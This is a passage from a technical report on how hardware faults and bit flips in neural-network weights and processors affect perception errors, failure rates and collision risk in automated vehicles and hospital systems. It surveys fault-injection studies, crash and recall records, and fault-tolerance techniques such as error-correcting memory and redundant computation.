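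Register faults most often cause crashes, much as they did in the language-model experiments of Chai and colleagues. Faults in the special function units, which calculate functions such as exponentials, caused the most wrong labels. The Jetson Nano has only one block of processing cores, so a damaged register affects a larger part of the work than on the RTX card, which has 38 blocks.

The register figures are probably too high for a typical register, because the team chose to test only ten registers that the networks use often. This method also misses faults in the GPU's scheduler and other hardware that doesn't appear in any instruction. Like every simulation, it shows what a fault does but not how often faults occur.

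### Flipping bits in software

The method that needs the fewest resources does not model the hardware. The researcher loads a trained network, flips a bit in a weight or an activation, runs some images through the network and compares the results with those of a fault-free run. Qutub and colleagues used this method for their object detectors.

*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) describes a fault injection tool from Intel. PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, lets a programmer attach a function to any layer to alter its output as the network runs, and the tool uses this to corrupt activations. It generates the complete list of faults beforehand and saves it, so that a team can test a modified network against the same bit flips. The user also chooses whether a corrupted weight stays wrong for one image, a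 batch or a whole data set.

The main advantage is speed. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested stuck bits in the weights of a small YOLO detector. The detector needed about 0.2 seconds per image, so their 112,358 injections, with seven images each, would take about 44 hours of computing.

A bit flip injected in software may not resemble the errors that a real hardware fault causes. A single faulty register in an accelerator can corrupt many outputs at once, and which ones depends on how the chip divides up the work. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) say in *MRFI* that the relationship between software injection and real hardware faults "remains unclear", although they also cite an earlier tool, Ares, whose results agreed with measurements on silicon.

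### Estimates that need fewer injections

Analytical methods replace some of the injections with assumptions. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues on their 2017 work, describes one such method, BinFI. It assumes that a larger change to a number is more likely to do harm, so if flipping one bit changes the label, flipping a higher bit should change it too. BinFI can then find the boundary between harmless and harmful bits by halving the search range each time, which takes about 5 tests for a 32-bit number instead of 32. It found 99.56% of the critical bits.

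The assumption can fail, for instance when rectification turns a huge negative sum into a harmless zero but leaves a moderate positive error unchanged. Statistical models of how errors add up, such as the one by Huang, Xue and colleagues, need even fewer tests but make stronger assumptions.

Hybrid methods record the pattern of wrong values that a fault causes in a circuit or a GPU, then replay that pattern in software. This is fast and more realistic than flipping a single bit. But Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues point out that the patterns depend on the chip and on how it schedules the work, so a team with a new chip has to record them again.

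### How far the levels disagree

Tonetto and colleagues ran the same ten networks with software-only injection and with their circuit-level method. They counted the share of faults that changed the top label:

| Network | Software only | Circuit level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% | 2.7 |
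| ResNet-50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
| Mean of all ten | 2.98% | 0.55% | 5.4 |

Software injection starts from a value that is already wrong. In the circuit, many faults disappear before they produce such a value, for example because the array multiplies a corrupted weight by zero. The software figure therefore overestimates how often a random hardware fault causes a failure. To use it in the FIT formula, one would also need the share of hardware faults that reach the software, which software injection can't measure.

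The software figures are 1.6 to 10.9 times too high, depending on the network, so no single correction factor works for all of them. The ranking also changes. In software, the two transformers look by far the most fragile, but at circuit level MobileNetV2 is slightly worse. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet tie in software, but GoogLeNet is nearly twice as vulnerable in the circuit. An engineer who relied on software injection alone could choose the wrong network.

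Studies at the same level also disagree. Jonckers and colleagues simulated an 8-bit systolic array, as *ENFOR-SA* does. Their highest corruption rate is 30%, for the worst register type in a tiny network, while *ENFOR-SA* reports a mean of 0.55% over whole arrays and much larger networks. The 2025 retrospective lists estimates ranging from about 0.09% to 1.6% from seven years of work on image networks. Anyone using a corruption rate in a calculation therefore needs to know the network, the number format and the location of the fault.

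### How many injections are enough

A network has far too many bits to test each one, so researchers test a random sample. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues use this formula for its size:

n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p × (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e the margin of error, and p the expected share of faults that do harm. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Since nobody knows p in advance, researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01, misprinted in the paper as 0.01%), a layer with 27,648 possible faults needs 7,128 injections.

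For very large N the formula settles at

n = t² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e² = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² = 9,604

so a population of 100 million faults needs no larger a sample than one of 50 million. This looks odd, but it is how opinion polls work as well.

A margin of error of one percentage point is fine when half the faults do harm, but it would be of little use when only 0.5% do, because the range would run from 0 to 1.5%. Rare events vary less, so with 9,604 injections the margin for a share of 0.5% is about 0.14 points, which is still more than a quarter of the share. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about 76,000 injections.

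Small samples give unreliable estimates of rare failure rates. In the 2017 study, 0.03% of flips in the shared buffer changed NiN's label, which is one changed label in 3,000 injections. The true share could plausibly be six times higher, or close to zero.

Sometimes none of the injected bit flips causes a failure. If the true share of flips that cause one is p, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 independent injections is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so with 95% confidence the share is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, dividing 3 by the number of injections gives this upper limit. The same rule applies to beam tests, where a chip that makes no errors in 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre could still have a rate of up to 0.4 FIT.

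A test with zero failures therefore gives an upper bound on the chance that an upset causes a failure, and whether that bound is low enough depends on the size of the memory. For a memory with 1,000 raw upsets per billion hours, a bound of 3 in 10,000 means at most 0.3 FIT. For one with 100,000 raw upsets, the same bound means at most 30 FIT.

These formulas account for the error from sampling faults, but not the error from the choice of images. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues tested YOLO on seven images, and one of them, a crowded picture of horses, gave clearly more harmful faults than the others. Their margin of one percentage point applies only to those seven images, not to the streets a car will drive on, and testing more bit flips would not change that.

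### From 25.6 million weights to a FIT rate

Suppose a car or a hospital computer stores ResNet-50 in FP32. Its weights take up

25.6 million × 32 bits ≈ 819 megabits

At an assumed raw rate of 1 FIT per megabit, the memory suffers 819 upsets per billion hours. Geissler and colleagues measured a corruption rate of 1.8%, which gives

819 × 0.018 ≈ 15 FIT

and would put the weights alone above a 10 FIT target for the whole chip.

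But the 1.8% comes from flips in only 9 of the 32 bit positions, and a particle can hit any of them. If flips in the other 23 do no harm, the average over all positions is 1.8% × 9 ÷ 32, or about 0.5%, and the result falls to about 4 FIT. This meets the target, whereas applying the 1.8% to all 32 positions misses it.

The raw rate matters even more. Li and colleagues' 20.49 FIT per megabit is an estimate for 16-nanometre chips. The 28-nanometre measurement behind it was 157.62 FIT per megabyte, or about 20 per megabit, which they reduced by 35% to correct a mistake in the original paper. That leaves about 13 per megabit. These two values give a range:

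| Raw rate (FIT per megabit) | With 1.8% for every bit | Corrected for bit position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 15 | 4 |
| 13 (28 nm, measured and corrected) | 189 | 53 |
| 20.49 (16 nm, extrapolated) | 302 | 85 |

The corrected figure is five to eight times the target when calculated with the sourced rates. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have one or two events a year at 4 FIT and about 31 at 85 FIT.

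However, the higher rates probably don't suit this case. They apply to on-chip memory, whereas 102 megabytes of weights would normally sit in separate memory chips, which have a different upset rate. They are also rates for memory without error correction, and error correction would remove most single flips. Both values come from one measurement, so the true spread between products must be wider than 13 to 20. The calculation is more useful for showing which inputs matter than for predicting the rate for a particular car.

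Another problem is that the corruption rate is measured per image, but a flipped weight stays flipped from one image to the next. Two extreme cases show how much this can matter, using the assumed 1 FIT per megabit and a camera with 20 frames a second.

If 0.5% of flips corrupt every image and the rest corrupt none, 4 FIT is the correct rate of harmful events, but each event affects many frames. A harmful flip halfway through an hour's drive would corrupt the remaining 36,000 frames.

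In the other case, every flip corrupts a random 0.5% of images. After a minute, or 1,200 frames, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one frame has been wrong. Nearly all of the 819 upsets would then cause a failure, so the failure rate would be close to 819 FIT, although most failures would last a single frame.

Real networks are probably nearer the first case, because a flip in the top exponent bit tends to ruin the output for image after image, and most other flips do almost nothing. But a slightly wrong weight may matter only for the occasional pedestrian the network can barely detect. To find out, researchers would have to keep each fault in place throughout a long and varied drive, as Intel's tool allows, and report how many flips ever cause harm and for how long.

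### What defective chips add

This calculation covers only faults caused by radiation. Data-centre operators look for processors that repeatedly give wrong answers, so they miss the one-off errors caused by single particle strikes. The two fault rates therefore largely add up, and one can't be used to check the other.

According to Google's figures, from Mitra and colleagues, about one processor in a thousand silently corrupted results, with a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking. Turning this into a failure rate for a neural network again requires the probability that a wrong value changes the network's result. The average over random bit flips is a poor guide to that probability, because a defect affects the same circuit every time.

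Suppose a car had a chip like that. If its defect behaved like the average fault in *ENFOR-SA*, 0.55% of the wrong values would change a label, giving about 4,500 FIT, or one wrong label in 25 years of continuous running. If the defect were in an accumulator like the worst one that Jonckers and colleagues tested, 30% of the wrong values would change a label, and the chip would produce a wrong label every five or six months of running. If only one car in a thousand had the defect, the average rates across all the cars would be 4.5 and 246 FIT. These figures are only illustrations, since Google checked its own processors and workloads, and a network might use the faulty circuit much more or much less.

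Newer work on GPUs is closer to the hardware that runs neural networks. Some of the defects that Zheng and colleagues found appear only with particular data, so an estimate based on general stress tests will be too low. Their study is more useful for understanding how defects behave than for estimating how common they are.

The radiation part of these rates applies fairly well elsewhere, because a given chip has about the same rate of neutron-induced faults in a car as in a server hall at the same altitude, and engineers can correct for differences in altitude. The share of defective chips is harder to predict for cars, because the stricter tests for automotive chips should lower it, while the harsher conditions in a car should raise it.

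Hospital servers are more like Google's machines, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is a more reasonable first guess for them. At that rate, a hospital with ten servers would have about a 1% chance of owning a defective one. But Google has many thousands of similar machines to compare and staff to find the bad ones. A clinic with one computer for its scans has neither, so a defective chip may stay in use much longer there, even if defects are equally common.

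## What corrupted perception does to a vehicle, in simulation and on the road

The failure rates calculated so far count wrong labels rather than crashes. Later frames, other sensors, tracking software, the planner and the car's inertia can each keep a network's error from causing harm. To find out how much they help, researchers inject faults while a simulated car drives.

### How a car absorbs a wrong frame

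The number of chances a car has to correct a mistake depends on its speed and on how often it processes an image:

frames per metre = frames per second ÷ speed in metres per second

| Speed | 7.5 frames a second | 20 frames a second | 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.9 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 50 km/h | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 120 km/h | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the car's camera delivers 20 frames a second. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, so the car can travel another 6 metres, or eight frames, before it has to brake. If the network misses her in one frame, the car travels 70 centimetres further before braking and still stops in time. If it misses her for a full second, the car hits her at about 37 km/h. The real margin is smaller, because brakes take time to reach full force.

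Random misses rarely come in long runs. If a network had an independent 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, the chance of it missing her in nine consecutive frames would be one in a billion. Real misses are less independent, because a cause such as a dark coat persists from frame to frame, but a corrupted weight can make the network miss her in every frame for as long as she is in view.

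Tracking software limits the effect of a single faulty frame. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts an object's position and then moves the prediction only part of the way towards the new measurement. Suppose the car in front is a steady 30 metres away, the filter moves a fifth of the way each time, and an error doubles the measured distance to 60 metres for one frame. The estimate rises to 36 metres, then falls back as correct measurements arrive. If the error lasts ten frames, the estimate reaches about 57 metres, and the planner works with a gap almost twice the real one.

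Other sensors help too, because a lidar may still detect an object the camera network missed. A heavy car also responds slowly to a wrong command. An extra 3 m/s² of acceleration for a tenth of a second raises its speed by only about 1 km/h.

The way a system handles stored information can also prolong an error. The software in the Tempe car erased a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her, and some networks use part of their output for one frame as input for the next.

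### Random faults in two complete driving systems

Most of the experiments described so far used recorded images, where a wrong output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car according to the software's commands, so the next image shows the consequences. *AVFI* (2018) was an early tool for closed-loop tests. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it used software to approximate hardware errors in a car's sensors, processors and memory. In *Kayotee* (2019), Jha, Tsai and colleagues added bit flips in the processors themselves. They tested NVIDIA's driving software but withheld the numerical results for proprietary reasons.

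*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports results from applying a third tool, DriveFI, to two complete driving systems. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove three simulated freeway scenarios and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove three urban ones. The team counted a hazard whenever the car came within 1 metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

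They first flipped one or two random bits in the results of GPU instructions, 800 times in each of the three freeway scenarios. Of these 2,400 faults, 1.9% silently changed the final throttle, brake or steering command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None caused a hazard, but the true hazard rate could still be as high as about one in 800 faults.

The experiment left out an important kind of fault, corrupted stored weights, because Jha and colleagues assumed that error correction protected the memory and caches. Each of their GPU faults affected one instruction, but some objects stayed misclassified for up to eight frames, about a second at the 7.5 frames a second they used. They note that production systems work at 60 to 100 updates a second, so a one-frame error there would last about a tenth as long.

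The team then skipped the hardware and wrote wrong values directly into the software's outputs, using 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. Random single faults again caused no hazards. When the team repeated random faults over 10 to 100 consecutive frames, Apollo drifted up to 0.7 metres from the lane centre, close to the 0.8-metre limit, compared with 0.34 metres before.

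Holding a wrong value for many frames was more dangerous, but timing still mattered. In one run, DriveAV had the wrong throttle value for 30 frames, or about four seconds, and sped up. Its software then braked until the effect was undone. In a run with Apollo, an error of the same length came when the car had too little time to stop.

### Guided injection and what it leaves out

Random injection wastes most of its runs on moments when nothing is close to the car. DriveFI therefore also has a guided mode, which uses a quantity called the safety potential:

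safety potential = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

A positive safety potential means the car is safe. DriveFI learns from earlier runs how each variable in the driving software affects the next ones. It then examines a fault-free drive frame by frame and predicts which single faults would reduce the safety potential to zero or below. The team tests only those faults in the simulator.

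In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) when another vehicle cuts in and reduces the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. At that speed, even a small increase, Δv, noticeably lengthens the stopping distance, by about v × Δv ÷ a, where v is the car's speed and a is its braking deceleration. If the fault adds 0.3 m/s and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs another 1.4 metres to stop (33.5 × 0.3 ÷ 7). That is a small part of a 20-metre margin but most of a 2-metre one.

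Each urban scenario had 98,400 possible faults (2,400 frames times 41 fault types), and testing them all would have taken 615 days. The guided search took under four hours to select 561 faults across the three scenarios. Simulating these took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up, but they compare the time to test every fault in one scenario with the search time for all three, and they leave out the 54 hours of simulation. With both corrected, the method is about 760 times faster than testing every fault.

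The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 frames, or about nine seconds of driving in 16 minutes. These frames typically fell when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake for one. The search chose the throttle most often (24% of the selected faults). It also chose the object class that the software assigned after combining all the sensors, but never the class reported by the camera alone, presumably because other sensors could correct it.

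The 82% is easy to misread as the chance that a fault causes a hazard. That chance is

P(hazard) = sum over all faults of (chance that the fault occurs × 1 if it causes a hazard, or 0 if not)

Guided injection finds faults for which the second factor is 1, but provides no information about the first. If every possible fault is counted equally, the 460 hazardous ones are about 0.16% of the 295,200 in the three scenarios. This percentage is not a real frequency, because a particle strike may be far more likely to produce some of the 41 fault types than others, and some may never result from a hardware fault. The percentage also depends on the driving scenario. The search found no critical faults in the first urban scenario, where the other vehicles were all in another lane, while 0.36% of the faults in the third scenario were critical.

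Guided results can help an engineer decide where to add a check. Estimating a crash rate would require sampling hardware faults and driving situations in proportion to how often they occur, or weighting the guided results to match those frequencies.

### A corrupted weight for the whole drive

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested the missing case, a weight that stays wrong, on two systems in the CARLA driving simulator. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research system that drives by itself with one front camera. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that works in more than 250 car models and relies on the driver to take over when necessary.

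In each run, the team flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight, saved the corrupted network and let it drive a curved road in cloudy weather. They chose the weight either at random, from 1,000 sites, or from a list of the weights that mattered most to the network's accuracy. They ranked the weights by

importance = (gradient × weight)²

where the gradient measures how much the network's error changes when the weight changes slightly. A hazard meant following another vehicle too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance, for example 0.1 metres.

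| System | Corrupted weight | Hazard | Collision | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | None | 0% | 0% | Not available |
| LBC | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | Not available |
| LBC | Among the 500 most important | 12% | 12% | Not available |
| LBC | Among the 50 most important | 14% | 14% | Not available |
| OpenPilot | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
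| OpenPilot | Among the 500 most important | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| OpenPilot | Among the 50 most important | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Random faults crashed LBC in about one run in 17, whereas Jha and colleagues saw no hazard in 2,400 GPU faults. This is probably in large part because the faults in LBC persisted, so it used the corrupted weight in every frame. LBC also has no second sensor and no safety checks to catch a bad output. In one run, a fault misplaced one of the five points that mark out LBC's path. The car followed a curve through all five, turned too wide and hit a wall.

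The effect of bit position described earlier may explain the 5.9%. Two random flips in a 32-bit weight have a 1 in 16 chance (6.25%) of including the top exponent bit. The similarity could be a coincidence, but when Schmedding and colleagues varied the bit position, single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards and flips in the mantissa the fewest.

OpenPilot rarely crashed because its software often detected a problem and handed control to the driver. The most common alert meant that the planner could not find a workable path. It appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults but only 4.0% of runs with faults in the 50 most important weights, even though faults in those weights caused far more hazards. They presumably more often produced plausible outputs, which the planner followed, than absurd ones, which it rejected, compared with random faults. The low collision rate also depends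 on the driver responding in time, which the operator in Tempe did not do.

The team chose two-bit flips because standard error-correcting memory can detect but not correct them. A car with such memory would therefore detect the error and could stop or reload the network. The collision rates apply to a car that keeps driving after detecting the error, or to one without error-correcting memory. Three-bit flips can escape detection, and they caused slightly more hazards in LBC than two-bit flips, but they should be much rarer.

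### Missed, phantom and late detections at an intersection

Researchers can also leave out the network and study how each kind of wrong detection affects a car, whatever caused the error. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that had to cross a road by finding a gap between five vehicles with right of way. They altered the list of vehicles as it passed from perception to control. They then compared the odds of a collision (the chance of a collision divided by the chance of no collision) in 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them.

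| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without added errors |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.20 |
| A blind region 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| All positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 |
| All distances scaled by a random factor | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The effects depended heavily on the scene. Rotating the positions 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. Removing or inventing the first vehicle in the row raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same to the third reduced them to a quarter. The shorter delay made no significant difference, but the longer one tripled the odds. The crossing vehicles reached 54 km/h, and at that speed they covered 4.4 metres during the shorter delay and 8.7 metres during the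 longer one.

The experiment also compared intermittent errors with permanent ones. In intermittent runs, the software randomly set the error on or off in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds, with a chance between 1% and 50% that it would be on. In permanent runs, it did this only once, at the start, so the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. On average, errors were active about 18% of the time in both modes, but the odds of a collision rose by a factor of 2.34 with intermittent errors and 3.86 with permanent ones.

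The regression results imply that about 1.3% of the runs without added errors ended in a collision, compared with about 3.0% of the intermittent runs and 4.8% of the permanent ones. The same total amount of error therefore caused about twice as many extra collisions when it came in one continuous stretch. Only about 18% of the permanent runs contained an error. If the others crashed at the same rate as runs without added errors, about one in five of the runs with an error ended in a collision.

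The paper's second measure, the smallest distance between the car and another vehicle, is less convincing. It averaged 8.62 metres in normal runs and 1.73 metres less in permanent runs. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in every run that contained an error, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres (0.182 × 8.62). Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps a side effect of switching on the injection software. The collision figures do not show this problem, since the odds of a collision did not rise when the chance of an error was 1% or 5%.

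None of these errors started as a bit flip. Applying the results to hardware faults would require knowing how often a fault makes a network lose a vehicle for several seconds. Qutub and colleagues measured something close to this when they held a bit at 1 for 126 frames, but they used a different network and road.

### Tests on a car's own kind of computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the type of embedded computer a vehicle might carry, while a simulator on another machine supplies the camera images. Such tests include delays and scheduling problems that an ordinary simulation leaves out. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used this set-up in *FaultGene*, with an NVIDIA Jetson computer that received images 10 times a second and sent driving commands 100 times a second.

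They injected one, three or five bit flips into the perception, planning or control software. Flips in perception did the least damage and flips in control the most, which is consistent with DriveFI's tendency to select throttle faults. The tracker and planner may correct a wrong detection before it affects the vehicle, but only the next command can correct a wrong steering command.

They also dropped camera frames at random and measured how often the car completed its task:

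| Task | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |

At 10 images a second, a 10% loss means about one missing frame a second. This hardly affected a car following another but made nearly half the overtaking attempts fail. A failed attempt may mean only that the car did not complete the manoeuvre, not that it collided. Even so, a missing frame can matter, because overtaking depends on up-to-date positions for several vehicles at once.

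*FaultGene* is a language model that writes such tests. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. Running the tests takes as long as before, so a campaign of 1,000 runs would shrink only from 440 hours to 203. The three tasks ranked in nearly the same order in the generated tests as in the hand-made ones, but the results were not identical. With 10% of frames dropped, the car completed 62% of overtaking attempts in the generated tests and 55% in the hand-made ones.

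### Disengagements and crash reports

Simulations can't show how often such errors occur on real roads. The longest public record comes from California, which has required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. In *Hands off the wheel in autonomous vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed early reports covering over a million miles. According to Jha and colleagues' summary in the Kayotee paper, machine-learning problems caused 64% of the disengagements and computer-system problems as many as 36%.

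The two percentages don't separate hardware faults from machine-learning failures. The 36% covers computer-system problems, which can also include crashed programs and processors that could not keep up. It also covers only problems that somebody noticed. If a flipped bit made the network miss a cyclist and the test driver braked, the company would probably have reported a perception failure, which would count toward the 64%.

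The figures are also dated, because they describe test cars from about a decade ago. In later California reports, each company still describes the causes of disengagements in its own words and decides how much detail to give. Companies also drive on different roads and have different rules for when a test driver should step in, so a lower disengagement rate does not necessarily mean a more reliable computer.

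Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or driver assistance was in use shortly before impact. Nascimento and colleagues examined the reports from 2021 to 2025 and found that intersections were among the most common crash locations, and the most common for crashes in which the vehicle was moving and someone reported an injury. They point out that the reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate because they don't account for how far the vehicles drove.

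The collision reports are less likely to miss events than disengagement data, since a collision is harder to overlook than a driver's decision to take over. But they mainly describe what was outside the car, such as the road, the weather and the other vehicle, along with the damage. These details do not show whether poor training, a bug or a flipped bit caused the collision.

### Recalls over software and over a short circuit

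Recalls give more information about causes because the manufacturer has to describe the defect. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because it could let them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo has also recalled software that could let its cars enter floodwater. It addressed both problems by changing the software, as Avride did with its lane changes.

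A software cause is plausible in such cases because the behaviour recurs. If several cars running the same program make the same mistake in the same situation, their shared design explains it far better than separate particle strikes do. As with medical devices, recalls therefore provide little evidence about transient faults.

Tesla's recall of January 2025 covered about 239,000 cars whose main computer could short-circuit, leaving the driver without an image from the rear-view camera. Tesla changed the way the computer starts up and offered to replace damaged units. The recall is good evidence that computers in cars can develop permanent faults in large numbers. But a driver can see that a screen is blank, and the recall is not evidence that a computer kept running and gave the driving software wrong detections.

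### Has a flipped bit in a neural network caused a crash?

As of October 2026, no investigator appears to have publicly traced a crash to a fault in a processor running a neural network. Schmedding and colleagues write that transient faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes", but they cite a 2013 article by Junko Yoshida, *Toyota Case: Single Bit Flip That Killed*, about a lawsuit over unintended acceleration in a Toyota whose engine controller did not use a neural network. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a single flipped bit could stop a task that controlled the throttle, which is evidence that such a crash was possible but not that a bit had flipped in that car.

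Jha and colleagues make a similar argument from a Tesla crash, which they attribute to a design problem, the late recognition of a vehicle ahead. They add that "one can imagine" a hardware fault causing the same delay, a possibility supported by their simulations rather than by the crash.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such crashes don't happen, because few would be expected so far. A fleet of 3,000 cars running around the clock accumulates about 26 million hours a year. At the 4 to 85 FIT calculated earlier for one network's weights, the fleet would have between 0.1 and 2.2 harmful corruptions a year, and the experiments above suggest that most would not end in a collision. Defective chips could add more, but nobody has published a rate for cars.

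To identify such a crash, an investigator would need several records that a normal crash report does not contain. The most important is the exact input to the network, recorded before any compression. The investigator could replay that input on a fault-free computer to check whether the network would normally have made the same mistake. The amount of data is manageable, since six cameras at 640 × 480 pixels and 10 frames a second produce about 55 megabytes a second, or 3.3 gigabytes for a one-minute buffer.

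The car would also have to save the network's output for every frame, along with the state of the tracker and planner. Without the output, a replay in which the network detects the pedestrian correctly proves little, because the network may also have detected her correctly that night and a later stage may have ignored her. The clocks of the sensors and computers must agree to within a few milliseconds, or the replay may combine images and lidar data that the car never used together.

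To find a corrupted weight, investigators need a copy of the weights that were in memory at the time of the crash, which they can compare with the version the company installed. LBC's 21 million weights take up only 85 megabytes, but ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the car would have to save the weights before shutting down. If the saved weights are correct and the replay still gives a different result, the fault may have affected an activation or a calculation.

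A replay can differ slightly from the recorded output even without a hardware fault, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently. These differences may change a detection close to the confidence threshold. Jha and colleagues had to write synchronisation software for Kayotee because even fault-free simulated drives did not repeat exactly. Investigators would therefore need to replay the input many times and check whether the recorded output falls outside the normal variation.

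Finally, the car should record every error that its memory corrected or detected, with the time and address, as well as the chip's temperature, voltage and restarts. A burst of corrected errors just before the crash would make a hardware cause more likely, though it would not prove one. Investigators should also keep the computer and run the recorded input on it under similar conditions. This might reproduce a permanent or intermittent defect, but not the effect of a particle strike, which investigators could examine only if the car had saved the network's output or its weights.

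## How systems detect and tolerate hardware and software faults

To prevent an accident, a system has to detect wrong values while it is running or limit the damage they can do. Engineers can add protection at several points, from the memory cell to the network's final output, but every method misses some errors. Most of these methods don't protect against software bugs, which need other remedies.

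### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. Take the four data bits 1011 and three check bits, each of which is 1 if its group of data bits contains an odd number of 1s:

| Check bit | Data bits in its group | Value for 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| a | First, second, fourth | 0 |
| b | First, third, fourth | 1 |
| c | Second, third, fourth | 0 |

If the third data bit flips, check bits b and c no longer match the data, but check bit a still does. Only the third bit is covered by b and c but not a, so the memory flips it back. If the first and second bits both flip, the same two check bits fail to match, and the memory would wrongly flip the third bit. Designers therefore add a check bit that covers the whole word. It still matches after two flips but not after one, so the memory can report a double error instead of changing a third bit. This method,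 called single-error correction, double-error detection (SECDED), can still treat three flips as one.

Larger words need proportionally fewer check bits. A common arrangement uses 8 for every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more memory.

Two particles will almost never hit the same word, because at the assumed 1 FIT per megabit, all of ResNet-50's weights together suffer one upset in about 140 years. The greater risk is a single particle that flips several neighbouring bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated particle strikes on small INT8 networks, assuming that a third of strikes flip more than one bit. They measured how long a network could run before it needed a fresh copy of its weights. SECDED multiplied that time by 1.62 when the weights were replaced after a 5% rise in the network's error, but only by 1.07 when they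 were replaced after a 50% rise.

Error-correcting memory also protects only stored data. If an arithmetic unit miscalculates, the memory stores the wrong result with check bits that match it.

### Doing the calculation more than once

In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, and a small circuit compares their outputs. Because of the delay, a brief dip in the supply voltage hits the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same error in both. A mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong, so the processor can raise an alarm but can't correct the result.

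Lockstep requires a second core and the power to run it. Both cores must also produce identical outputs in the same order, which is hard to arrange on a GPU that schedules thousands of threads in parallel. Designers can instead run the whole network twice and compare the results. Doing this on one chip needs no extra hardware, but it halves the chip's frame rate, and both runs would use the same damaged circuit or corrupted weight.

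With three copies, a majority vote can also supply the right answer. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Winograd Convolution for Cost-effective Neural Network Fault Tolerance*, report that this adds more than 200% extra computation, while a design with two self-checking copies adds more than 100%. They reduced the overhead of fault-tolerant designs by 55.77% on average by using Winograd convolution, which gets the same result with fewer multiplications (16 instead of 36 for a small block). Triplicating only the most vulnerable parts, as Adam and colleagues did with their surgical network, also reduces the extra computation.

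Voting works well only if the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy gives a wrong result once in 100,000 runs. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong in the same run is then

3 × 0.00001² = 3 in 10 billion

But if 1% of the errors come from something that affects all three copies, the chance is at least 1 in 10 million, more than 300 times higher. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The copies might share a power supply, a clock or a cooling fan, or read their weights from the same corrupted memory. Giving each copy its own power supply and memory would help, but adding a fourth copy would not.

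### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a checksum can test a product without repeating the whole multiplication. Let A hold the activations and B the weights, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

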